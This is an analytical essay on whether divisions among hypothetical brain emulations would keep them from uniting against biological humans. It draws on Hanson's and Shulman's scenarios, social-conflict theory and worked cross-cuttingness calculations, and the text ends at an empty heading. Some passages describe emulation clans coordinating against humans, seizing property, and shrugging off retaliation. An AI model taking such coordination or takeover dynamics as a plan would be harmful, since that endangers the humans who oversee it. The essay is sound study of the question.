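# Cross-cutting divisions among brain emulations and the risk of a split between emulations and biological humans

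## Emulations, group loyalty and the question at issue

A brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one, but economists, philosophers and neuroscientists have studied at length what would happen if somebody did. One political worry is that emulations might come to see themselves as one people and biological humans as another. The line between the two groups is the substrate boundary, where "substrate" means what a mind runs on.

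One reply to the worry about a split between emulations and biological humans is that emulations would also be divided among themselves. Some would run much faster than others, and they would work for competing employers, be copies of different people, and live on machines with different owners. Political scientists and social psychologists have long studied how several overlapping divisions affect human societies, and their findings make up most of the evidence there is. How reassuring those findings are depends on whether the divisions only split emulations from one another or also put some emulations on the same side as some biological humans.

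### What an emulation would be

*Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes scanning one person's brain in fine detail, turning the scan into software and running the software on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, it behaves essentially as the scanned person would. The method does not require anyone to understand how brains produce thought, because it copies intelligence instead of designing it.

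Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation can produce the right outputs by any means, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes as the original. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions quite well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

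The difference can be hard to see from the outside. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three co-authors (2026) connected a roundworm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked much like a real fly, but they learned nothing about worms or flies from it. The difference matters a lot for group loyalty, because every argument from human psychology assumes that an emulation has its original's attachments and resentments and doesn't merely talk as if it did.

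An emulation is data plus a machine to run it on. Loading the data onto a second machine creates a second person with the same memories and habits up to that moment, and the two then grow increasingly different (Hanson 2016, *The Age of Em*). All the emulations copied from one original person make up a copy clan.

An emulation's speed depends on how much is spent on running it. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power, at about twice the cost, but about the same amount of memory. Slowing down an already very slow emulation therefore saves little, because memory is its main expense. Hanson expects cost to stay roughly proportional to speed up to at least a million times faster or slower than a human. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation experiences about two years and nine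 months in one calendar day, and if a biological human takes a minute to answer a question, the emulation experiences a wait of nearly seventeen hours. Existing machines are far too slow for this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one model with as many neurons as a human brain, its wiring estimated from ordinary brain scans, needed some 14,000 graphics processors and still ran at least 65 times slower than real time.

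Somebody also has to own the machine, and whoever controls it could in principle pause, slow down, copy or delete the mind running on it. Hanson expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds because it could lead to torture or slavery. An essay at Econlib (2016) points out that biological humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so they could enslave the copies unless law or conscience stopped them.

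A human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The largest whole-brain wiring map to date covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and researchers have imaged roughly one cubic millimetre of it, or 0.00007 per cent, finely enough to see individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. The fly map is not yet an emulation, because it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength (Mineault, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an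 AI model that will learn from about 14,000 hours of scans of roughly 100 people. Scans of that kind do not resolve single neurons.

### Hanson's scenario

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written by far the most detailed account of a society of emulations. *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that emulations become cheap while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. AI has advanced so much since then that this order of events now looks doubtful. But whichever comes first, the question about factions still arises if large numbers of emulations live alongside biological humans.

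In Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson wrote that once renting an emulation is substantially cheaper than a human's subsistence wage, emulations take over the economy and most humans have to retire. An employer who can copy workers has little reason to copy any but the best. Hanson told Paula Klein of MIT in an interview that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans; in the book, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. With so many copies competing for each job, wages fall to within about a factor of four of what the hardware costs to rent. A typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed.

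In this scenario, biological humans can no longer earn wages and instead live on their investments in the emulation economy. As a group they are rich and get richer quickly, even as their share of all wealth shrinks. But a human who owned nothing when the emulation economy began would have nothing to live on, so Hanson advises people to hold assets or insurance against this.

Emulations in such a world would run at different speeds, and a large enough difference would prevent normal conversation. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a couple who work at 10,000 and 100 times human speed. Emulations would have different employers, some of which might also employ biological humans. Each would belong to a clan of copies of the same original person, and Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even an identical twin. Each would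 also depend on the owner of its hardware, which might be a firm, a clan, a biological human or the emulation itself. Hanson's longer list of divisions includes region, age, sex, wealth and whether an emulation remembers the time before emulations.

### From membership to bias

These memberships would matter little unless they changed how emulations treated others. Social psychologists usually explain such effects with social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. According to the theory, people base part of their identity on the groups they belong to. Because they like to think well of themselves, they want their groups to compare well with others. This leads to intergroup bias, which means rating or treating members of one's own group better than members of another. Even a trivial distinction between groups can produce this bias. In a study published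 in 1971, Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they belonged to a group that preferred paintings by Klee or to one that preferred Kandinsky, but had actually assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and kept none himself. The boys tended to favour their own group, and often gave it less than they could have when doing so widened its lead over the other group.

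The theory is about humans, but a faithful emulation would have its original's social habits, so the human evidence should be taken seriously, with some reservations. Employers would have chosen the originals for their productivity, so the emulations would be very unrepresentative of humanity. Nobody knows what "us" would mean to a person with ten thousand copies. The bias seen in Bristol was also much milder than hostility, since the boys shortchanged the other group a little without setting out to harm it. Expropriation or violence would take something more, such as a grievance or a fight over resources.

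### Cross-cutting, aligned and internal divisions

A division is cross-cutting when it places some members of each main group on the same side. For example, if a town of Catholics and Protestants has two factories that both employ people from each church, a strike at either factory puts Catholics and Protestants on the same picket line.

Two divisions are aligned (political scientists often say "reinforcing") when they split people along the same line, so that you can tell which side of one a person is on from their side of the other. If every Catholic in a town rents and every Protestant is a landlord, a quarrel about rents is also a quarrel between Catholics and Protestants.

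An internal division splits one group into parts, none of which shares members with the other group. For example, the town's Catholics might quarrel bitterly for years over whether to hear Mass in Latin, but neither side would include any Protestants.

In real towns, divisions cross to varying degrees, which political scientists can measure. It is also hard to tell from a division's label whether it cuts across the one between emulations and biological humans. For example, a firm that employs both gives them something in common, while two firms that employ only emulations divide emulations from each other without linking any of them to biological humans. If nearly all workers are emulations and biological humans live on dividends, as in Hanson's scenario, the conflict between labour and capital closely follows the substrate boundary and may sharpen it.

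Writers on emulations tend to treat all these cases simply as conflict. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, lists possible conflicts between emulation cities, between fast and slow emulations, and between rich and poor clans. These divisions are real and might well produce wars, but the conflicts the review describes are all among emulations.

Suppose that emulations split into four factions that compete for contracts and distrust one another, and that no faction includes a biological human. This society is divided, but within each faction every colleague and ally is an emulation. In a dispute with biological humans, say over a tax on computing hardware or over land for data centres, no emulation risks losing a human colleague in its faction. The factions may distrust one another too much to agree on a plan, or they may just as well find that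 the tax is the one thing they all oppose. Each may also try to get the land before the other three do.

If two of the factions included biological humans, as partners or fellow employees, seizing human property would mean taking it from their own side, and the members who would lose by it would be present when the faction decided. Factions made up only of emulations lack this tie to humans, however many factions there are. A faction losing to its rivals might look for human allies, much as a weak state looks for a patron. Such an alliance would at first be a bargain that either party could drop once it stopped being useful. It might grow into a common membership, but rivalry among emulations is not enough to produce one.

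Emulations could be deeply divided yet hostile to biological humans in every faction, or united and friendly. Hanson expects them to feel gratitude toward humans, though not respect, and to leave humans alone much as people today leave retirees alone. The economist Bryan Caplan predicts conflict. Settling whether emulations would form one bloc does not settle which prediction is closer to the truth. The argument from divisions therefore contains two claims that need separate tests: that differences of speed, employer, original person and hardware owner would prevent emulations from uniting against biological humans, and that those differences would make emulations less hostile to them.

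## Political theory: why crossing divisions are thought to keep the peace

The idea that overlapping memberships hold a society together is more than a century old. The German sociologist Georg Simmel wrote about such memberships in *Soziologie* (1908), part of which *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* adapts into English. He distinguished concentric social circles from intersecting ones. A person's nation, social class and subdivision of that class are concentric because each contains the next. Someone who also belongs to several clubs and scientific societies is in intersecting circles, and few other people share the same combination. Simmel was mostly interested in what belonging to intersecting circles contributes to individuality. He expected it to cause conflict within and between people, and to force them to compromise as well as assert themselves.

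The American sociologist Edward Ross turned the idea into an argument about peace in *The Principles of Sociology* (1920). Ross thought that every conflict in a society gets in the way of the others, unless they divide people along the same line, in which case they strengthen each other. A society with a dozen conflicts along different lines could therefore be safer than one with a single big split.

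Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that members of many groups give each group only part of their energy, so no single fight absorbs them completely. They also quarrel early and often, before grievances pile up. Close-knit groups tend to suppress quarrels, and the ones that break out anyway are fierce. If Hanson is right that emulations would trust their copy clans more than people now trust their families, the clans would be close-knit in this way.

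Seymour Martin Lipset applied the argument to democracy in a 1959 article that he reworked for *Political Man* (1960). He thought that people who are pulled in several political directions have an interest in keeping political conflict mild. Peter Blau and Joseph Schwartz argued in *Crosscutting Social Circles* (1984) that crossing divisions bring people together even if they prefer their own kind, because nobody can favour their own kind in every respect at once. A lawyer who likes the company of lawyers will make friends of other religions if lawyers come from several religions. An emulation that likes the company of engineers will meet biological humans only if some of the engineers are human.

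These writers agree that crossing helps, but they rely on at least four different mechanisms, and some of these need much more than others.

### People with loyalties on both sides

The best-known evidence comes from the Nuer, a cattle-herding people of the upper Nile. *The Nuer* (Evans-Pritchard, 1940) describes them as having no rulers or courts of their own. If a man was killed, his close relatives in the male line had to kill the killer or one of his male-line relatives, unless they accepted cattle as compensation. Yet a feud could not continue within a village, or last long between nearby villages. It could last only between groups that lived close enough to fight, but far enough apart that fighting did not cut off the peaceful contacts they needed.

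The anthropologist Max Gluckman explained this in "The Peace in the Feud", a radio lecture he published in 1955 (translated into Russian as *Мир в междоусобном противостоянии*, 2011). Nuer men could not marry within their clan or with any woman to whom they could trace kinship within six generations. They therefore had to find wives in groups they might one day have to fight, and in practice they married into nearly all the groups nearby. A husband needed the goodwill of his wife's family, because her brother had a duty to help her children and could put a dreaded curse on them. Many men also lived away from their male-line relatives, among neighbours from other groups.

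After a killing, each side had members who stood to lose from a feud. A man living among the avengers might lose his life, and others might lose the help of their in-laws. These men had reason to press their relatives to settle. Gluckman noted that part of this was his own guess, because Evans-Pritchard does not report that relatives settled out of fear for a kinsman who lived among the enemy.

Gluckman's clearest case comes from Elizabeth Colson's fieldwork among the Tonga of Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. A man of the Antelope clan killed a man of the Lion clan. The British put the killer in prison, but the Lions still broke off relations with the Antelopes who lived nearby. They shunned the Antelope men in their own villages, and wives from one clan could no longer live with husbands from the other or cook for them. Then the son of an Antelope woman and a Lion man fell ill and died. A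 diviner blamed the spirit of the man who had been killed, which had received no blood money. The mother pressed her male relatives to settle, and the Antelopes offered compensation through their in-laws among the Lions, who made peace.

The case is good evidence that a feud makes life miserable for people with ties on both sides, and that they push for a settlement. It is weaker evidence that such ties prevent revenge, since the killer was in a British prison. The men Colson interviewed said that in earlier times, those living among the other clan would have run home. If people with ties to both sides can leave one of them when trouble starts, they no longer press for peace between the two.

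This mechanism works only if some people belong to both groups, care about both and have some influence in at least one. A division purely among emulations cannot link them to biological humans in this way. An emulation with friends in two rival emulation firms has good reason to prevent a war between the firms, but those friendships give it no reason to protect biological humans from either firm.

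Having members from every background is not enough either. Simmel's example is the Catholic clergy, who came from every social group but gave up their old ties, and even their names, on entering, so an individual priest did not belong to several groups at once. Emulations copied from people of every nation and religion would be in much the same position if copying cut them off from their families and countries.

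### Mediators and people who lose by a fight

Settling a Nuer feud also required a go-between, the leopard-skin chief, a ritual expert whom the Nuer connected with the earth. He sheltered the killer and urged the victim's family to accept cattle, threatening to curse them if necessary. The threat allowed the family to take the cattle without looking cowardly. Evans-Pritchard compares these discussions to a game in which everybody knows when to stand firm and when to give way, but he was present at only one and otherwise relied on what Nuer told him.

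The chief could not force anyone to do anything. In many areas he came from outside the leading clans, which made him easier for both sides to accept. He could succeed only if both sides already wanted to settle, and he could do little about feuds between large, distant sections of a tribe. Neighbours wanted to settle because they had to go on living together. Nuer country floods in the rainy season and dries out afterwards, so groups separated by miles of water might share a watering place later in the year.

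A go-between doesn't have to belong to either side, but someone must expect further dealings with the other side and stand to lose them. A division among emulations could provide the go-between. For example, a firm made up only of emulations might stay out of a dispute between biological humans and a rival firm, and offer to mediate. If it sold a lot to both parties, it would also want the dispute to end. However, this motive would come from its trade with humans and would exist even if emulations had no factions. A firm that had no use for humans might prefer to let its rival fight them.

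### Opponents who change from issue to issue

In the societies that Coser thought most stable, people face different opponents on different issues. A farmer may oppose his neighbour over taxes in spring and need his support over a dam in autumn. Both have a reason not to do each other lasting harm, and neither has time to develop a settled hatred. Conflict with one group also leads people to ally with others, sometimes including former enemies or people they had no ties to.

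Internal divisions are more useful here, because groups can be allies without sharing any members. Suppose that one faction of emulations has 40 per cent of the votes in a legislature, another has 35 per cent, and biological humans have 25 per cent. Any two can outvote the third, so each faction may need the humans at some point and has a reason to stay on tolerable terms with them. If the first faction had 60 per cent, it could win every majority vote without allies. The humans would also lose their value as allies if conflicts were settled by force instead of votes and they had little force to offer.

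The mechanism needs different issues to matter at different times, and it fails when one issue becomes more important than all the others. Among the Nuer, for example, when one section of a tribe fought another, its members set aside their own unsettled feuds and fought together. Gluckman describes the same pattern at every level. Neighbouring districts joined forces against more distant ones, and all the Nuer tribes might unite against foreigners. Once the outside enemy was gone, they split up again. Their divisions were often deadly, but because they were nested, like Simmel's concentric circles, they did not stop the larger group from acting together.

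Simmel saw the same thing in alliances, whose members put their differences aside during a struggle and often fall out after winning it. He also thought that a struggle forces a group to centralise. The effect is milder in peaceful politics. Lipset and Rokkan (1967), in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, describe most large Western parties as collections of groups that disagree about many things but dislike their rivals more than each other. Rival factions of emulations might likewise unite against biological humans and fall out again only after winning, when it would be too late to help the humans.

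### The cost of recruiting for one cause

*Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence* (Gubler, Selway and Varshney, 2016) reviews recent work on civil war that considers how a rebel leader persuades people to give up their ordinary lives for a cause. If nearly everyone in an ethnic group is poor and nearly everyone outside it is rich, potential recruits see the grievance around them every day, and the leader has an easy case to make. If both groups include rich and poor people, the leader has to work harder to convince recruits that their group as a whole is badly off.

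The leader also benefits if the group lives in one region, because recruits are easier to find, news travels faster, and neighbours can watch and punish those who refuse to join. The same three authors found that riots in Indonesia did not fit this argument. Riots take little of people's time, so the argument may apply only to violence that needs long, organised commitment.

A group can be hard to organise against another even when no one belongs to both, so differences among emulations could by themselves help keep the peace with biological humans. A leader would find it hard to organise emulations scattered over many data centres and running at very different speeds, and a rich clan might not feel wronged. But rich and poor clans would share some grievances, for example if the law forbade every emulation to own the machine it ran on. Existing factions might also make recruitment easier,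 because a leader could win over four faction heads instead of millions of individuals.

### Peace without crossing

Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-born political scientist, objected that deeply divided societies can be stable if their leaders cooperate. For much of the twentieth century, Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists had their own parties, unions, newspapers and broadcasters, and mixed little. Their leaders kept the peace by governing in coalitions, sharing out jobs and public money in proportion to each group's size, letting each group run its own affairs and giving each a veto over what mattered most to it. Lijphart called this consociational democracy. Selway (2011) introduces a way to measure crossing in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, and partly blames Lijphart's theory for political scientists' loss of interest in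 cross-cutting divisions.

One reply is that class cut across religion in the Netherlands, since the Catholic and Protestant parties both included workers and employers. Power-sharing has also failed elsewhere. It broke down in Cyprus in 1963, three years after independence, and did not prevent civil war in Lebanon in 1975. Still, Lijphart's point that crossing divisions are not the only way to keep the peace stands, and it is encouraging for anyone who expects few ties between emulations and biological humans.

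A settlement of this kind works only if followers obey their leaders and both sides keep believing they would do worse without it. The second condition looks hard to meet in Hanson's scenario. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience a ten-year agreement as ten thousand years, and they could become much stronger during that time.

### Ranked and unranked groups

Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of ethnic conflict, distinguished ranked systems from unranked ones in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985). In a ranked system, ethnic group and class coincide. His examples, according to Gubler and colleagues, are past race relations in the United States and South Africa, and India's caste system. In an unranked system, such as Malaysia's, each ethnic group has members in every class.

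On the simple theory, unranked systems should be more peaceful than ranked ones because class cuts across ethnicity. Horowitz thought that having few economic links between groups makes conflict harsher and secession more likely, but he also saw a danger in unranked systems. A group with its own rich and poor is almost a complete society, so it can imagine driving the other group out and managing alone. A dominant group in a ranked system usually needs the people below it to do the work. Such a system can stay quiet for generations because the people at the bottom are too frightened to rebel, so quiet is poor evidence of good relations. When a ranked system breaks down, the result tends to be a social revolution.

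The ranking in Hanson's economy would be unusual, because the humans living on their investments would need the emulations far more than the emulations would need them.

Defenders of the theory can answer that belonging to the same class is a weak tie. A rich Malay and a rich Chinese Malaysian may have similar incomes and never meet. The Nuer had a similar tie in the age-set, a group of men initiated in the same period. Every man belonged to one, and the age-sets cut across the tribe's territorial divisions, but they never acted as organised bodies. Evans-Pritchard saw little merit in the common belief that such a system unites a tribe just by sorting its members into layers. Crossing divisions probably do more to keep the peace when they put people into a shared family, firm or union that a fight would damage. An emulation and a biological human who only had similar incomes or opinions would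 lose much less by fighting.

### Does crossing cause peace or follow from it?

People marry, trade and hire across a division more readily when it is already safe, and they may stop when they expect violence. These ties and peace would then occur together even if the ties did nothing to keep the peace. Both could also have a common cause. Nuer neighbours needed each other's pastures and water, which might explain both why they intermarried and why they settled their disputes.

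Evans-Pritchard himself thought that Nuer paid compensation mainly because they feared violence, and that the threat of it worked only at close range. Feuds between neighbours might therefore have ended quickly because neighbours could easily hurt each other, whether or not they had in-laws on the other side.

Some evidence suggests that ties between groups help keep the peace, rather than only resulting from it. The marriage rules forced the Nuer to marry into other groups whether or not relations were good. The Anglo-Egyptian colonial government tried to separate the Nuer from the neighbouring Dinka. Tensions between some of their settlements grew worse, and the policy eventually failed because the ties between the two peoples were too strong. Because the government imposed the separation, an earlier breakdown of peace is less likely to explain the tension. But this is only one case, and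 the government did more than cut ties.

Gluckman suggested that a people with different marriage rules would provide a better test. Among the Bedouin of Cyrenaica, in what is now eastern Libya, Islamic law allowed marriage within the group that had to avenge a killing. If marriages between groups restrain feuds, groups that marry among themselves should find their feuds harder to settle. The answer also matters for policy, because if crossing divisions only result from peace, a law that made firms employ both emulations and biological humans would do little to prevent a split between them.

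## How far each of the four divisions crosses the line between emulations and humans

Divisions by speed, employer, original person and hardware owner could each group some emulations with some biological humans, or could match the division between emulations and humans almost exactly. Political scientists have a measure of how far one division cuts across another.

### Measuring crossing

Selway devised the measure, called cross-cuttingness or CC, to compare countries. It runs from 0, when two divisions are fully aligned, to 1, when knowing a person's side of one doesn't help you predict their side of the other.

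Selway illustrates this with two invented societies, Jupiter and Saturn. In both, half the people are Blue and half are Green, and half follow a religion called Alpha while the rest follow one called Beta. On Jupiter, half of the Blues and half of the Greens are Alphas, so CC is 1. On Saturn, every Blue is an Alpha and every Green is a Beta, so CC is 0.

The groups don't have to be the same size for CC to be 1. On another of Selway's planets, Mercury, 40 per cent of people are Blue and 60 per cent are Green, and only a fifth of each colour are Alphas. CC is still 1 because colour doesn't predict religion. Similarly, emulations' divisions could cross the substrate boundary perfectly even if emulations greatly outnumbered biological humans.

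To calculate CC, count the people in each combination of groups, such as Blue Alphas. Then work out how many there would be if the two divisions had nothing to do with each other. For each combination, square the gap between the actual and expected numbers and divide by the expected number. The sum of the results is the chi-square statistic, χ². Then

CC = 1 − V, where V = √(χ² / (n × m)).

Here n is the number of people, and m is one less than the number of groups in the division with fewer groups. V is Cramér's V, a standard measure of how strongly two classifications are associated.

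Switzerland scores 0.70 for language and religion, against a world average of 0.72. Its German and French speakers both include many Protestants and many Catholics, but nearly all its Italian speakers are Catholic. Israel has the lowest score because its Arabic speakers are mostly Muslim and its Hebrew speakers are almost all Jewish.

### Why counting groups is not enough

Most research on diversity has used a simpler measure, fractionalization, which is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. Subgroup fractionalization is the chance that they belong to different combinations of groups. Jupiter has four combinations, each with a quarter of the people, so it scores 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. Saturn has two, each with half the people, so it scores 0.5.

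Researchers often take a higher score to mean a greater risk of conflict. By that standard Jupiter is more dangerous than Saturn, although its divisions cross and Saturn's don't. Selway then imagines that all the Blues on Saturn convert to Beta. This huge change gives everybody the same religion but leaves subgroup fractionalization at 0.5.

The opposite mistake is to take a large number of groups as a sign that divisions among emulations will protect humans. In a population of 200 biological humans and 800 emulations, suppose the emulations form four factions of 200, none with any human members. Counting the humans, there are five equal groups, and subgroup fractionalization is 0.80. If the population is instead divided between two firms, each employing half of the humans and half of the emulations, it is only 0.66. The society with four factions is more fragmented, but its CC is 0, compared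 with 1 for the society with two mixed firms.

### An invented population

The table applies CC to the same thousand people, one division at a time. The numbers are illustrative. In the *Introduction* to Hanson's book, there are many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions.

| Division | 200 biological humans | 800 emulations | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, while humans work | 100 at each of two firms | 400 at each firm | 1 |
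| Employer, once all humans retire | 200 retired | 400 at each firm | 0 |
| Speed | 200 slow | 40 slow, 760 fast | 0.11 |
| Original person | 2 have copies, 198 have none | all are copies of those 2 | 0.01 |
| Hardware | 150 own machines, 50 own none | 40 own machines, 760 rent | 0.29 |

The calculation for speed goes as follows. Of the thousand people, 240 are slow, or 24 per cent. If speed had nothing to do with being an emulation, 24 per cent of each group would be slow, which is 48 humans and 192 emulations. The other 152 humans and 608 emulations would be fast. In fact 200 humans and 40 emulations are slow, and no humans and 760 emulations are fast. Each of these four numbers is 152 away from the expected one, so

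χ² = 152²/48 + 152²/192 + 152²/152 + 152²/608 = 481.3 + 120.3 + 152 + 38, or about 791.7.

Each division sorts a thousand people into two groups, so n is 1,000 and m is 1. V is therefore √0.7917, or 0.89, and CC is 0.11.

### Speed

Biological humans all think at about the same speed, so speed can put humans and emulations on the same side only if a fair number of emulations run at about human speed. This might happen early on, since the first emulations run near human speed in *Variations*, a late chapter of Hanson's book. If half of the 800 emulations ran at that speed and the rest were fast, CC would be 0.59. But most emulations soon move to roughly a thousand times human speed. Typical speeds may then fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them, but even at a hundred times human speed, an emulation could hardly chat with a human.

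Hanson expects speed to work much like social class. Emulations cluster at a few common speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below it, and more than three of these steps separate a biological human from a typical emulation. Managers and programmers run faster than other workers. Faster emulations have higher status, emulations at different speeds develop different cultures, and cities may have separate districts for them. Biological humans would live far outside those cities.

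Many of the slow emulations would be retired. Hanson thinks that after a few centuries of experience an emulation becomes too inflexible to compete for work, and can then live on cheaply at a much slower speed. Like biological humans, retired emulations would see only a small part of what happened around them, could lose everything if the emulation economy collapsed, and might look like easy targets for theft. Both groups would therefore have good reason to defend the same property laws, which is probably the most useful tie that speed could create between emulations and humans.

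Retired emulations might not be much help, though, because some would be far slower than any human. Slate Star Codex describes one that lives on the interest from tiny savings by running at a thousandth of normal speed, and so experiences one week every twenty years. In the table, this emulation and a biological human would both count as slow, but they could not hold a conversation.

Slow emulations might also have very little political power. Hanson thinks that giving each emulation one vote would work badly, and that votes in proportion to speed might work better. Suppose the thousand people in the table adopted this rule, with slow emulations running at human speed and fast emulations at a thousand times human speed. The 200 humans and 40 slow emulations would have 240 votes, and the fast emulations would have 760,000.

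### Employer

Division by employer crosses the line between emulations and humans better than any other division in the table, but only while humans have jobs. Hanson told Klein that humans can keep working alongside ordinary machines because the two are good at different things. But an emulation is so like a human that if it is better at one job, it is probably better at nearly all of them. Hanson also thought the whole change could take as little as five years.

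CC would fall well before the last human retired. If only 20 of the 200 humans had retired, and the rest still worked at the two firms, it would already be down to 0.71, and if half had retired it would be 0.33. The reason is that the retired are a new group with no emulations in it. (The emulations that retire to a slower speed would change this a little, if they saw themselves and retired humans as one group.)

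After that, the division between employers only separates emulations from each other, though it could still be strong. In Hanson's scenario, employers copy whole teams at once, and the members work, spend their free time and retire together. They might let each other read the surface of their minds while hiding their feelings from outsiders.

A team may include members of several copy clans, as Reason notes. If every team had one member from each clan, team and clan would cross perfectly, and an attack by one clan on another would break up every team. This should help keep the peace among emulations, but biological humans belong to neither teams nor clans. Peace among emulations could even hurt humans, because emulations that get on well can more easily act together.

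Humans might still belong to firms as shareholders. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) paraphrased Hanson as predicting that emulations would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers now dominate shareholders. A human shareholder and an emulated employee both want their firm to do well, but they want different things when it divides its income between wages and dividends.

A sensible investor also owns shares in many firms, and Hanson advises people to spread their assets. Someone with a stake in every firm wants the whole emulation economy to prosper, but has no reason to side with one firm against another. Human investors would therefore be poor allies for any particular firm, and might struggle to find allies themselves. Hanson also recommends mixing human and emulation institutions, which might create closer ties if both groups did real work in the same organisation.

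### Original person

Copy clans hardly cross the line between emulations and humans, because so few humans would have copies. In the table, two living humans share clans with the 800 emulations, and the other 198 belong to no clan. CC remains 0.01 if the emulations form ten clans instead of two and the eight additional originals are dead.

Even two living originals may be too many to assume, because Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. The earliest clans would then have no living original, and CC would be 0. The originals' families might provide some ties. If each of the two living originals had twenty living relatives, and the relatives and emulations saw themselves as one family, CC would rise to 0.13. The difference in speed would make these ties hard to keep up.

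The result depends entirely on who gets copied. If each of the 200 humans had four copies, every clan would consist of one human and four emulations, and CC would be 1. Scanning might become cheap enough for this, but employers want copies of the best workers, which strongly favours making many copies of a few people. Hanson expects large clans to discriminate against small ones. In *Variations*, the top clans slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital.

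Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that some copies would be loyal enough to die for one another. Shulman called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members were ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

An employer could save an emulation when it was most alert and well rested, make a copy for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. But the emulations would have to accept deletion, and most people would try to escape.

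Shulman gave several reasons why some might accept deletion. Some people already think that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and that deletion is therefore no worse than forgetting an evening as long as a recent copy lives on. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other people care more about a cause than about their own lives. A soldier who would die for her country might do so any number of times if other copies could carry on her projects.

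The survey question is about a person's successor, though, and copies made from the same original are more like siblings. Shulman's answer was that an emulation that makes two copies and cares about both equally will usually get more of what it wants if the copies also care about each other equally. So even an emulation that cares only about its own successors has reason to train them to be loyal to one another. The clan could test copies' loyalty in staged situations. It could also replace each copy after a short time, before its values had a chance to change.

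If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a slightly more productive clan can outbid its rivals for machines, and emulations who insist on staying alive can no longer afford the hardware they need.

Hanson disagreed with Shulman in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that in both nature and human organisations, the winners often enforce shared values on a small scale, as in a team or a firm, but much less on a large one. Copies that do different jobs will learn different things, and there may be no way to merge them again. A clan that keeps replacing them with one standard version loses what they learned. Hanson also thought that contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wanted from loyalty. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware.

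Hanson's objections are stronger against a single superorganism running the world than against loyal clans. He accepted that copies of the same highly trained worker would agree on values somewhat more easily, and in his later book emulations trust their clans more than any other group. Copies therefore seem likely to be unusually loyal to each other, though perhaps not loyal enough to die when asked.

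At best, this loyalty has both benefits and drawbacks for biological humans. It deepens the divisions between clans but brings in hardly any human members. It could also weaken ties that cross the boundary, if an emulation had to choose between its clan and a human colleague. Very loyal clans might be dangerous enemies. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other but only by losing 90 per cent of its own members. Ordinary people would see that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat it as routine because it could soon replace those members. Humans might rely on threats of retaliation for protection, but these would do little to deter such a clan.

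Clans could make peace with one another in ways not open to humans. Shulman suggested that rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, with copies from every clan that signed. The clans would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so no inspector could carry secrets home. Nobody can reset a biological human, so humans could not join on the same terms.

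### Hardware owner

In Hanson's scenario, most emulations rent their hardware, while biological humans could begin as very large owners of land, shares and patents because they originally owned everything the emulation economy grew out of. In the table, three quarters of the humans own machines and 95 per cent of the emulations don't, which gives a CC of 0.29, higher than for speed or original person. Even so, a conflict between owners and tenants would look a lot like a conflict between humans and emulations.

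The same facts give a different CC if each group consists of a machine owner and that owner's tenants. Suppose each of the 190 owners has four emulated tenants. Each human owner's group is then one fifth human, like the whole population. The 40 emulation owners' groups contain no humans, and the 50 humans without machines belong to no group. With these groups, CC is 0.50.

Which number is more useful depends on the dispute. If two human landlords are competing for customers, or one is suing the other, the tenants of each may want their own landlord to win. If the dispute is about rents, tenants have the same interest even though they have different landlords, and most of the people on the other side are biological humans.

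Rent would also be contentious. A typical emulation earns little more than it costs to stay in existence, and according to Hanson it may spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting its hardware. A rent increase that would only annoy a human tenant could force an emulation to run more slowly or stop altogether. During such a dispute, an emulation would take little comfort from sharing a machine with a human who owned it.

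Humans would probably own a shrinking share of the hardware over time. Reason predicts that emulations will outwit human investors, so wealth will move to companies and institutions that emulations control. Large clans would also buy stakes in the firms where their members work.

This would raise CC. If the owners were 40 humans and 160 emulations, a fifth of each group would own machines, and CC would be 1. If 200 emulations owned all the machines and humans owned none, CC would still be 0.75, because most emulations would own nothing either. A campaign against landlords would then set emulations against each other, which might make it less dangerous to humans. But CC would be high even though humans owned nothing and had lost the rents they lived on and most of their bargaining power.

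### What the measure leaves out

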